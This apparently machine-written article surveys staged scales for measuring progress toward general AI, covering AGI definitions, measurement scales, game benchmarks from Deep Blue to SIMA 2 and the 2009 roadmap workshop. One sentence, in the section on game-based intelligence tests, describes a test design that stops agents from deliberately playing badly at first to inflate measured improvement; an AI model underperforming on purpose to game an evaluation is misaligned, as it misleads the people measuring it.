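# Staged capability milestones as a scale for general AI: from game performance to human-level dialogue and learning

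## What a staged scale of general AI is and what it must do

A staged scale of general AI is a set of levels, in a claimed order, for measuring how far AI has come toward the breadth of human ability. Researchers, forecasters and AI companies have proposed such scales. Many start with a modest task, such as playing a video game, and end with something close to the full range of human abilities, such as open-ended conversation, learning a new subject and holding down a job. Each level is based on one or more capability milestones, which are tasks or tests that count as a sign of progress when an AI passes them.

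The upper end of such a scale is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning an AI system with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. Narrow AI, by contrast, does only one well-defined task, such as playing chess or predicting the shape of a protein. Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Four years later Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the same term, unaware of Gubrud's use, when his former employer Ben Goertzel needed a book title. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that the working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial. IBM also credits Goertzel with the term "narrow AI".

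The term AGI spread without agreement on what it covers. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine definitions of AGI or related concepts in *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper that proposed "Levels of AGI". In OpenAI's charter, AGI means highly autonomous systems that do most work of economic value better than people can. The roboticist Murray Shanahan defines it as a system that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a person can. A machine that did most paid work well but could learn nothing new could meet the first definition but not the second.

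### Why people want a scale

People who agree on every fact about a system can still disagree on the yes-or-no question of whether it is AGI. In September 2026 OpenAI released a model called Astra and suggested that AGI had arrived or was close. By some older definitions, AGI had been achieved several years before, as Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), while by others AI systems still lacked essential faculties. A scale lets each side mark the level it counts as AGI. Morris and colleagues place the view that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI at the lowest of their general levels, and the definition in OpenAI's charter near the top.

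Forecasters have another reason to use a staged scale, since the word AGI covers events that may happen many years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that language models drafted and researchers then checked and revised, gives the hypothetical example of a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both could be right, because the first is predicting when a system will exist and the second when it will change the economy. A scale with separate stages for these events would make it clear that the two forecasts are compatible.

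Levels also help people compare systems and write rules. Morris and colleagues model theirs on the levels of driving automation from the engineering body SAE International, which gave people a common language for policy on self-driving cars. The analogy has limits for rule-making. Several AI companies already tighten their safety measures when a model reaches a stated capability, but, as Sarma and colleagues note, the triggers are specific dangerous abilities, and a system may have one of those long before it is general. Anyone who tied a rule to a general level would also have to settle who may revise the levels. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades several families of AGI definition, credits Google DeepMind's levels with making it harder to shift a single threshold for AGI, but faults them for leaving later revisions to discretion.

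### The four choices behind every scale

Whoever builds a scale has to choose the tasks, order them, set a threshold relative to some group of people, and decide how to combine the separate results into one level.

No test covers everything people do with their minds, so the builder of a scale has to choose a sample. Morris and colleagues want tasks that people value in real life, even if those are harder to score. They require a system to be able to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help, but not to perform physical tasks. Burnell and colleagues start from psychology. They list ten mental faculties, including memory, attention and reasoning, and look for tasks that isolate each one. The same system can get different results under the two approaches. A program with a poor memory may write a good short essay, and only a test that isolates memory would reveal the weakness.

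Milestones for general AI are hard to put in order because most people's firm sense of which tasks are hard comes from watching other people. Burnell and colleagues point out that some tasks are easy for humans and hard for AI systems. For others, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers, the reverse is true. Someone building a scale could rank milestones by how hard adults find them, by the age at which children manage them, or by the date at which experts expect machines to pass them, but these rankings may not agree.

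"Human level" sets a threshold only once someone specifies which humans. The human baseline is the score a system is compared against, together with the people who produced it. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who already have the skill, so for English writing they count only people literate and fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues prefer a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The choice can change the result. A program that translates Finnish into English with a mistake in every other paragraph would outdo nearly everyone in a representative sample of Americans, since very few of them read Finnish, but almost no one in a sample of professional translators.

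The scale also needs an aggregation rule, which determines how scores on separate tests combine into a pass or a fail. Suppose that a system takes ten tests, that each score is the percentage of people it beats, and that the threshold is 50. The system scores 95 on nine tests and 5 on the tenth. It passes under an averaging rule, because its average is 86, and under the "most tasks" rule that Morris and colleagues use. It fails under an "every task" rule. Burnell and colleagues give a reason for the strict rule, which is that a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. But under a strict rule, a single badly made test can hold a system back, and many capable people would fail too.

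### When a test stops separating systems

Even a well-chosen test can saturate, meaning that scores become so high that it no longer separates systems. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a test saturated when the best systems are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest anyone has observed. When the best systems are indistinguishable but score well below the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. Reaching human level does not by itself mean a test is saturated, because two systems can both beat the human baseline and still differ measurably.

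Their index of saturation takes the gap between the best and the fifth-best score and divides it by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. With $R$ for the result, the index is

$$S = e^{-R^2},$$

which runs from near 0 (the test still separates systems well) to 1 (the differences are noise). Take an invented test of 10,000 questions. If the best system gets 92% right and the fifth-best 90%, the gap is about half the size of its uncertainty and the index comes to 0.78. If the fifth-best gets 80%, the index falls to 0.002. (In estimating the uncertainty they replace the number of questions with its square root, here 100, since otherwise very large tests would always look fresh.) They found saturation in 29 of 60 text-only benchmarks, the standard tests of the field, and more often in the older ones. The index has a blind spot, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. Five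 equally poor systems therefore score as high on it as five near-perfect ones, and someone still has to look at the scores themselves.

On a staged scale, a milestone with a fixed threshold still counts as passed after its test saturates, but the test can no longer rank the systems that have passed it. The scale's builder then has to add a harder level or stop distinguishing among the top systems.

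### Performance and generality

An AI system's capability can be measured by its performance and its generality. Performance is how well a system does a given task, usually compared with people. Generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do or learn. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, has high performance but low generality. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) cite it as a system with top-one-percent skill in a single field. In Musser's account, the first large language models were the reverse, general but barely articulate.

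The two dimensions are not fully independent, although Musser calls them that, because nobody can count the tasks a system "can do" without first deciding how well it must do them. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, so raising the target shrinks the range even if the system stays the same. This is the main point on which they disagree with Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that language models already were AGI because they could discuss or attempt almost anything. Morris and colleagues answer that a model which writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct is not yet general in the sense that matters.

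Their own scheme divides performance into fine grades but breadth into only two, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this and propose five levels of generality. Their objection is fair if the goal is to track progress, since a system that masters thirty kinds of task is broader than a Go program but still narrower than a human.

### What the level numbers mean

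Levels are usually numbered, which tempts people to do arithmetic with them. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing the information in them.

- An ordinal scale gives an order and nothing more. The hardness of minerals is his classic example. Any relabeling that preserves the order is as good as the original.
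- An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Differences mean something on it and ratios do not: 20 °C looks like twice 10 °C, but the same two temperatures are 68 °F and 50 °F.
- A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, like length, weight or a period of time. Only here does "twice as much" make sense.

A staged scale of AI is ordinal unless its builder shows otherwise. Levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 could just as well be numbered 1, 5, 6 and 7, and then level 4 would no longer look like twice level 2. Renumbering can also change which system has the higher average. Suppose one system is at level 1 in mathematics and level 4 in writing, while another is at level 2 in both. The first has the higher average, 2.5 against 2, but with the new numbers the second is ahead, 5 against 4. Stevens thought that psychologists who averaged ordinal scores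 often learned something useful, and asked only for caution about the conclusions. That caution is important in forecasting. If systems took two years to climb from level 2 to level 3, we can't infer from that alone how long level 4 will take. Morris and colleagues warn that the pace between levels may be uneven, and that a system that learns how to acquire new skills may advance faster.

### Cumulative order

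An ordinal scale puts levels in order. Most staged scales also imply that a system which passes one level passes every level below it. This stronger property is called cumulative order, and the idea comes from survey research. According to the encyclopedia entry *Guttman Scale*, Louis Guttman built attitude scales on it during the Second World War. A typical set of questions asks whether the respondent would accept immigrants in the country, in the town, next door, and in the family. Someone who says yes to the last will normally have said yes to the rest, so the number of yeses is enough to reconstruct every answer. In a 1944 passage reprinted in *Simple Pictures are Guttman's Ideal* (1998), Guttman showed that a set of yes-or-no items reduces to one quantity exactly when the answers, suitably sorted, form a regular stepped pattern.

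Here is the pattern for four invented AI systems and four invented milestones.

| | 1. Plays a board game well | 2. Passes a school exam | 3. Learns an unfamiliar game | 4. Holds a long conversation | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | pass | fail | fail | fail | 1 |
| System B | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 |
| System C | pass | pass | pass | fail | 3 |
| System D | pass | pass | pass | pass | 4 |

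Each system passes every test up to its level and none above it, so the level number fully describes its results. Anyone who knows that System C is at level 3 can fill in its row.

| | 1. Plays a board game well | 2. Passes a school exam | 3. Learns an unfamiliar game | 4. Holds a long conversation | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | pass | fail | fail | fail | 1 |
| System B | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 |
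| System C | pass | pass | pass | fail | 3 |
| System D | pass | pass | **fail** | pass | ? |

No single level describes System D, which can converse but cannot learn a new game. Level 2 leaves out its ability to converse, and level 4 implies that it can learn a new game. Counting the milestones it passes gives level 3, the least accurate of the three, because it gets both of the last two milestones wrong. Reversing the order of those two milestones would fit D but not System C, which can learn a new game but cannot converse, and is neither ahead of D nor behind it.

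Guttman's measure of fit is one minus the share of entries that break the pattern. In the second table, one entry in sixteen breaks it, so the fit is 0.94. That is high, but the misfit falls on one of the two most advanced systems, which are the ones people most want to place on the scale. Survey researchers with a large pool of questions search for the subset that comes closest to a cumulative pattern, as Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base* explains. A builder of AI scales could do the same by dropping milestone 3. This would restore the cumulative pattern, but the scale would no longer test whether a system can learn.

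Perfect cumulative scales are rare in human data, and the approximate ones mostly measure narrow attributes, such as particular arithmetic skills or which household appliances a family owns. General ability is extremely broad, so the cumulative order of AI milestones is a hypothesis that results from real systems can refute.

Eight proposals have made these choices in different ways:

1. games, from mastery of one to competence at many and at unfamiliar ones;
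2. the roadmap of a 2009 AGI workshop, which runs from video games through school to paid work;
3. lists of milestones with dates attached, from expert surveys and a public checklist;
4. two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, whose tests range from a video game to a two-hour Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which;
5. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which set most of their thresholds at percentiles of skilled adults;
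6. OpenAI's five levels;
7. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that rank systems by how efficiently they learn;
8. cognitive profiles, which keep a separate score for each ability, as in the work of Burnell and colleagues and in *A Definition of AGI* (2025).

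## Games as a scale: one game, many games, unfamiliar games

Games often form the lowest level of a staged scale because they have fixed rules and a clear result. Chess was the first game to become an AI milestone. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. People who play chess well can usually plan, weigh alternatives and learn from defeats, so it seemed that a machine would need those abilities too. Lehman and Miikkulainen recall in *General Video Game Playing as a Benchmark for Human-Competitive AI* (2015) that human-level chess was originally believed to require human-level AI.

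In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in a six-game match. It searched through the possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, at up to 200 million positions a second. It scored the positions it reached with a formula that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters, and picked the move that left it best off against the strongest replies.

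### The AI effect

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) reports that nearly all commentators concluded that if simple search and a massive database were enough to win, chess did not require intelligence. This reaction, in which people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, is known as the AI effect.

Schaul and colleagues call this an ever-moving goalpost, with some justification. People also treated arithmetic, memory capacity and theorem proving as signs of intelligence until machines surpassed humans at them. If every success leads to a new standard, no result can count as progress. Moreover, few people had said before the match that a win by search would not count.

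Skill at chess was arguably only ever evidence of general ability, and it turned out to be weak evidence, because a machine can play well without the ability to adapt that comes with a person's skill. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter imagine a change to the rules of chess. Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it.

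Commentators were therefore right to drop chess as a milestone for general AI, but they went too far if they concluded that the match had shown nothing. It showed that a machine can play world-class chess without any general ability, which many researchers had doubted. Critics will find it harder to rebut the charge of moving the goalposts if they don't say in advance what result would change their minds.

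### Counting the games one system can play

Deep Blue's weakness is a reason to count the games an AI can play instead of measuring how well it plays one. *Stages* (2017), a short wiki page by the user alexei on the forum LessWrong, proposes measuring progress toward AGI by how many games the best current AI can play "generally". Specialized programs can't be added together, so a company that builds fifty programs for fifty games would score one, not fifty.

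alexei thought that the methods of the time would probably work for more games but perhaps not for all, and listed three possibilities, at least one of which must be true:

1. Current methods will produce AGI as soon as they produce an AI that can play any game.
2. Current methods cannot produce an AI that can play any game.
3. An AI that can play any game is not necessarily an AGI.

The list covers every case, because if current methods can produce a system that can play any game, that system either is an AGI or isn't. But more than one possibility could hold, since current methods could be unable to produce such a system and it could also not be an AGI if it were built.

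How hard the milestone is to reach, and how much we would learn from it, depends on what counts as a game. Lehman and Miikkulainen would include trivia games, educational games and even computerized intelligence tests. If games are defined that broadly, an AI that can play any game is almost an AGI by definition, so the milestone no longer marks a stage on the way to AGI. If the games are only the four that alexei names (chess, Go, poker and StarCraft), an AI could reach the milestone much sooner, but we would learn less from it.

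Another problem with simply counting games is that tic-tac-toe counts as much as Go, and fifty versions of the same maze count fifty times as much as either. Comparing systems by breadth requires deciding how much weight to give each game.

### Universal intelligence: a weight for every environment

Legg and Hutter had proposed a mathematical answer ten years earlier. They define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and formally as

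$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning anything that chooses an action on the basis of what has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game. After each action it returns an observation and a reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
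- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum over all environments, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weight of an environment $\mu$ is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so each extra bit of complexity halves it. An environment with $K = 3$ has a weight of $2^{-3} = 1/8$, and one with $K = 5$ has a weight of $2^{-5} = 1/32$, so the simpler environment counts four times as much. The weights can reverse the ranking of two agents, as in the invented example that follows.

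| | Reward where K = 3 | Reward where K = 5 | Plain average | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.116 |
| Agent B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.056 |

Agent B has the higher average, but agent A contributes about twice as much to the sum because it does well in the simpler environment.

Some weighting is unavoidable, since there are infinitely many environments and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give the most weight to the simplest environments, based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that follows this principle will do best, on average, if simple environments count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts their link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Schaul and colleagues defend the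 weights on more practical grounds, arguing that they penalize overspecialization, much as we might question the general intelligence of a mathematical genius who can't tie his shoes.

A complex environment is not always harder than a simple one, however. The rules of Go fit into a few lines, but people study the game for a lifetime. An environment with an intricate structure can be easy if it gives full reward whatever the agent does.

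Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because chess, where it earns a high reward, has a small weight, and it earns almost nothing in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, repeats that action 90 percent of the time and acts at random otherwise. That program would lose to any chess player, but it can exploit simple patterns in a great many environments.

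Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because nobody can calculate $K$. To find the shortest program that describes an environment, one would have to run every shorter program and check what it produces. Some of those programs never stop, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them all, so one can find a short program but can't, in general, prove that no shorter one exists. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore looked for a practical test that approximates the definition.

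The definition also doesn't account for speed, so two agents that make identical choices get the same score even if one takes a million years per move.

### From all environments to games

Schaul and colleagues made the test possible to run by restricting the environments to games and replacing $K$ in the formula with the length of the game's description plus the logarithm of its running time, both of which a computer can measure. With base-2 logarithms, a game with a 20-bit description and a running time of 1,024 ($2^{10}$) steps has a complexity of 30. The tester then draws games at random, simpler ones more often, and averages the agent's results. The test can stop at any time, and the estimate improves the longer it runs.

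Each agent has a fixed amount of time for a game and decides when to switch from unscored practice to the scored attempt. This lets a cautious learner experiment without penalty. It also stops agents from gaining an advantage by playing badly on purpose at first, which they could do if the test rewarded improvement.

Games still have to be described in some language, and choosing that language brings back the problem of choosing tasks. The rules of tic-tac-toe take two pages in the language of Stanford's general game playing competition, but six lines in another language built for board games. Since each extra bit in a game's description halves the game's weight, whoever designs the language largely decides which games count most.

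Lehman and Miikkulainen dropped the weights and chose games that people already play. They proposed a competition in which a program faces a varied set of unannounced video games. The program receives only the picture and sound and acts only through simulated player controls. In earlier general competitions, programs received an exact description of each game and could use it to simulate the future, which human players can't do.

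They also added a threshold tied to people, which the mathematical versions lack. A program reaches human level when its average rank across the games is better than that of half the human players. Because current programs might fail the full test completely, they suggested beginning with games for young children. They warned against dividing the test too finely, since chess programs had passed a narrow test by a method with little relation to general AI. The 2009 workshop roadmap also includes learning video games from the screen as a scenario.

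### Atari and the human-normalized score

The first large results of this kind came from games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s and 1980s. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Nature* on a neural network called the deep Q-network, or DQN, which they had tested on 49 Atari games. DQN receives the pixels on the screen and estimates how many points will follow each joystick action. It mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate, then corrects its estimates based on the points it then receives. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

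Atari scores are hard to compare, because 1,000 points may be a triumph in one game and a few seconds' work in another. Researchers therefore use the human-normalized score:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}.$$

The random score is what a player gets by pressing buttons at random. A normalized score of 0 means no better than random, and 100 means equal to the human baseline. Suppose random play earns 1,000 points in a game, a human earns 2,000 and an agent earns 1,500. The agent's normalized score is (1,500 − 1,000) / (2,000 − 1,000) × 100 = 50. If scores were just percentages of the human's points, the agent would get 75 and random play would get 50 instead of 0.

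DQN scored above 75 on 29 of the 49 games. The baseline was a professional games tester with about two hours of practice on each game, while DQN trained for the equivalent of about 38 days per game. DQN beat the tester many times over at Video Pinball but scored nothing at Montezuma's Revenge, a game later used in one of the Metaculus questions. An average over all the games would have been a poor measure of breadth, because a few huge scores can lift it far above the typical result.

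In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 met the stricter "every task" rule by becoming the first system to beat the standard human baseline on all 57 games in the usual set. It learned a range of strategies, from exploring to collecting points, and a controller chose among them during training. The hardest games took billions of frames of play.

For both results, DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each game, so no single trained player could play them all. Agent57's 57 successes belong to 57 separate networks, and the one that learned boxing can't play pinball. Only the learning method carried over. On alexei's count, Agent57 scores 57 if "AI" means the learning program and 1 if it means the trained player. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the learning program would be the agent, but the enormous amount of play it needs would lower its score. People differ from both the learning program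 and the trained player, because someone who learns chess can still play checkers afterward.

### Gato: one network for 604 tasks

DeepMind's Gato, which Scott Reed and colleagues presented in 2022, was a single network that used the same weights to play Atari games, describe images, chat and control a robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. That is a low threshold, and O'Reilly's commentary *Closer to AGI?* points out that Gato was generally worse than models built for one purpose.

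Gato learned its games mostly by imitating recordings of specialized agents that had already mastered them. It could perform 604 tasks, but because it relied on other systems' learning, this is little evidence of whether it could have learned a new game by itself. O'Reilly also asks how many tasks would be enough for general intelligence, and whether anyone could list them.

Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, declared that "The Game is Over!" and that the remaining task was to scale up, with larger and faster models, more kinds of data and better memory. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that scaling was necessary but not sufficient. According to The Decoder, he thought machines still lacked basic concepts for learning how the world works and for planning. Gato's results could not settle the disagreement. The largest of its three versions clearly beat the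 smaller ones, but at 1.18 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) it was far smaller than the language models of the day.

### Unfamiliar games

By 2025 researchers were building game-playing agents on top of large language models. In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's SIMA Team presented a version of its Gemini model trained to act in 3D games. It sees the screen and controls a keyboard and mouse, as Lehman and Miikkulainen had wanted, and follows instructions such as "Gather wood". In the ten environments it was trained in, it roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate and came close to that of experienced human players.

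The team then tested the agent in two games absent from its game training, Minecraft and a Viking survival game called ASKA. In Minecraft it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor had managed only two types of task. The team also recruited people who had never played either game. On their first attempts at a selection of tasks, they succeeded about 19 percent of the time in Minecraft and 32 percent in ASKA. The SIMA Team concludes that the agent's initial ability in a new game is approaching a newcomer's.

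This baseline measures people when they are least skilled, since the team found that newcomers learn the basics within two or three tasks. SIMA 2 can also improve with practice in ASKA. Gemini proposes tasks, scores recordings of the attempts, and supplies the results for further training. After several rounds, the agent passed the success threshold on every task in a fixed set and sometimes beat the human reference scores. But Gemini assigned those scores, so they are weaker evidence than points awarded by the game.

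The tasks are also short, and carrying out an instruction is easier than working out what a game requires. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the harder skill in *AI GameStore*, using a language model to build simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the games platform Steam. Each of 106 people played ten of the games for two minutes each, or about ten or eleven players per game. Seven general models played the same games, which paused every second to give the models time to process their next actions.

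The best model reached 8.5 percent of the median human score. The models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games, so slow reactions don't explain the gap. They had the most trouble with games that required memory, planning or working out unstated rules.

The figure of 8.5 percent is a geometric mean across games (for 100 games, the hundredth root of the product), so it does not describe a typical game. Ying and colleagues divide each model's score by the human median, without subtracting the score from random play, and raise any result below 1 percent to 1 percent before taking the mean. All the models did very badly on 30 to 40 of the games and made some progress on the rest. A hypothetical model that scores 30 percent on 65 games and the minimum of 1 percent on the other 35 would have a geometric mean of $30^{0.65}$, or about 9 percent, although its ordinary average would be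 about 20 percent. If the minimum were 0.1 percent, the geometric mean would be about 4 percent. The human lead is large on any of these calculations, but its exact size depends on how the score treats total failures.

The models in that study, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the best. Epoch AI, a research institute, runs a test in which a model repeatedly plays Earthborne Rangers, an unfamiliar board game. Early models scored well below an expert player and barely improved with practice. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the top players. A higher average does not by itself show that a model learns from practice. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, is designed mainly to test that kind of learning.

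### Language models in the arena

Another way to keep a game test useful is to have models play each other. In August 2025, Google launched Game Arena on Kaggle, its data-science platform, with a chess exhibition between eight models (*Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*). It later added poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles in which players talk, accuse each other and vote. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that such a test can't saturate, because the opponents improve along with the models.

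In the chess test, each pair of models plays 40 games. A model receives the position and the moves so far as text, without a list of legal moves, and loses if it proposes four illegal moves in a row. Models tended to rely on a few memorized openings, according to *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), so a second version of the test starts each game from one of twenty popular openings.

The ratings use the Elo scale, on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will split the points. As of February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 1325, GPT-5.2 had 933 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 236. At those ratings, GPT-5.2 should take about 98 percent of the points against Claude Opus 4.5. Yet both scored below 10 percent of the human median in Ying and colleagues' casual games, where the differences among the top six models were not statistically significant. Results from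 a single game can therefore exaggerate the difference between two general models, just as they exaggerated Deep Blue's general ability. However, The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reports that the two Gemini 3 models led all of Game Arena's rankings that month. This suggests that some ability carries over between games, although Google both built those models and runs the arena.

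Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, combine ten games into one ranking and give each game the same total weight, regardless of how many matches it has. Five of the ten are board games in which both players see everything, so these games carry half of the ranking's weight. To make this visible, they had researchers rate how much each game requires each of six skills, including planning, language and reasoning about other minds.

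The claim that an arena can't saturate doesn't hold for two of the ten games, checkers and Four in a Row, which have both been solved. Perfect players always draw at checkers, and the first player can always win Four in a Row, so once two models play either game perfectly, further matches can't separate them. An arena also has no fixed threshold for human-level play. Its chess ratings set the weakest model at zero, so without outside calibration they can show which model is ahead but not whether any model has reached human level.

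### How the three possibilities have fared

The methods of 2017 seem unable to produce an AI that plays any game, if those methods mean training one network from scratch by reinforcement learning. The SIMA Team notes that such agents mostly failed outside the games they had trained on, and the field moved on to language models before anyone had built a universal player. This doesn't prove that the old methods could never have worked. Whether today's methods can produce such a player is an open question. The AI GameStore results support the view that they can't, but those results predate several generations of models, and the change in results on Epoch AI's board game shows how quickly such findings can go out of date.

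No one can yet test directly whether an AI that can play any game would be an AGI, because no such AI exists. Researchers can check whether skill at games and other abilities rise together, and so far they often don't. Agent57 beat the human baseline on 57 games and could do nothing else. The standard Gemini Pro model could converse, write code and solve mathematical problems, yet it succeeded at only 7 percent of the SIMA Team's game tasks. Training on games brought a smaller Gemini model close to human players but lowered its scores by about 15 percent on a mathematics test and 20 percent on a science test. These results are a problem for any scale that puts games at the bottom and claims that a system at one level also has the abilities of the levels below.

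Ying and colleagues still think that games can measure general intelligence, provided the test draws on every game people could invent and enjoy. They argue that people design games as small versions of real activities, so all games together would exercise nearly every human skill. They accept that their own 100 games cover only a small part of that range. Skills that take months to show, such as running a project or learning a profession, are harder to test this way. A game that tested them fully would have to last as long and include as much as the activity itself, which would make it hard to distinguish from school or a job.

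## The 2009 AGI roadmap workshop: from video games to school to paid work

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), published in *AI Magazine*, puts games, school and paid work on a single map. Twelve researchers produced it after a workshop at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville in October 2009. They believed that, technical problems aside, the main obstacle to AGI was the lack of a shared framework for comparing results. A technology roadmap typically shows one line of milestones from a known starting point to a desired result. The group began with neither, so they borrowed from the maps that drivers use, which show a whole landscape and leave the choice of route open. They based their landscape on the mental development of a child.

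### A map of growing up

The vertical axis comes from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought that children pass through four distinct stages:

1. Sensorimotor (birth to 2 years). Infants learn to reach, grasp, crawl and walk, to search for hidden objects and to use objects as simple tools.
2. Preoperational (2 to 6 years). Children can represent their experience in memory, drawings and language, but can't yet coordinate these representations logically.
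3. Concrete operational (6 years to adolescence). Children learn to reason about classes and categories and to work with numbers.
4. Formal operational (adolescence to adulthood). Young people learn to use deductive logic and to reason about hypothetical events.

The horizontal axis comes from Lev Vygotsky, who put more weight on the people and culture around the child. Adams and colleagues take three concepts from him. Internalization is a child's shift from thinking out loud to thinking silently. The zone of proximal development is what a child can't yet do alone but can do with help from a parent, a teacher or a more skilled friend. Tools of intellectual adaptation are the books, calculators and other aids to thought that a culture hands down.

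Human development runs diagonally across the map, from a newborn in one corner to full human-level intelligence in the opposite corner. Adams and colleagues placed each milestone according to how much cognitive development a person would need to reach it.

The horizontal axis is the weaker of the two, because Vygotsky's concepts are not stages. A toddler and a doctoral student each have a zone of proximal development, and picture books and calculators are both cultural tools. Most of the map's order therefore comes from Piaget's stages, which follow age. Even that order is open to dispute. Adams and colleagues mention a rival school of psychology that sees development as gradual rather than staged, and give the example of short-term memory for random letters, which improves steadily through early childhood.

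### The scenarios

Each milestone is a scenario: a set of tasks in a particular environment, with rules for how the system interacts with that environment. The paper starts with video games. The system isn't told in advance which games it will play, and it gets only a player's view and controls. Lehman and Miikkulainen later proposed much the same conditions, but here the time the system takes to learn counts as well as its score. The games could range from something simpler than Pong to three-dimensional shooters such as Half-Life, so this scenario covers a large area of the map rather than only the lowest stage.

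In the preschool scenario, a robot or a virtual character moves among activity centers where it can build with blocks, throw balls, talk with people or act out roles. Adams and colleagues like this setting because a small child's day mixes perception, movement, language and social life, and because psychologists already have many tests for children that age. They trace the idea to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that it might be better to simulate a child's mind than an adult's.

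The reading scenario does not require a body. The system works through the grade school reading curriculum and takes the same tests as the children. Even the earliest books are hard, because they tell much of the story in pictures, and a reader has to recognize what a character is doing from a single frozen pose. Older pupils also have to act as critics, judging the author's purpose, looking for misinformation and asking whether the book could have been better. Adams and colleagues considered this role new to research on language understanding. In a related scenario, story and scene comprehension, the system watches a cartoon and retells it in words, or turns a written story into a film sequence. Researchers could give children the same material and compare the results.

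In the school scenario, the system joins a real high school class as a figure in a virtual classroom, which the students see on a big screen. It receives the lesson, the textbook and everyone's behavior in symbolic form, so it doesn't have to recognize speech or process video. If no software can do that translation, human staff do it without the students' knowledge. The evaluation covers the system's academic progress, its approach to problems and what its classmates think of it. It may also cover the system's effect on how much the other students learn.

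The last scenario with its own heading is the Wozniak test. In a 2007 interview Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, doubted that there would ever be a robot that could walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Adams and colleagues turned his remark into a procedure:

1. The robot starts outside the front door of an ordinary home. The householder has agreed to the test but knows nothing special about robots and has no connection to the team.
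2. It rings or knocks, explains itself and waits for an invitation to enter.
3. It finds the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment.
4. It makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room.

The robot may ask questions, and will need to, but nobody may help it physically. Adams and colleagues estimate that a ten-year-old could do this in the vast majority of homes after a week of instruction and practice. They also think the test would be very hard to cheat on, because programming a robot for every kitchen would cost more than building one that can learn.

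### Paid work as the endpoint

Adams and colleagues refer to seven scenarios, but only these six have headings. The seventh is probably the employment test proposed by Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, because his name appears on the finished map beside the label "Human-Level AGI". In a 2005 article, Nilsson argued that real human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the tasks people are paid to do. Adams and colleagues adopted this as their practical goal and described the coffee test as a special case of it.

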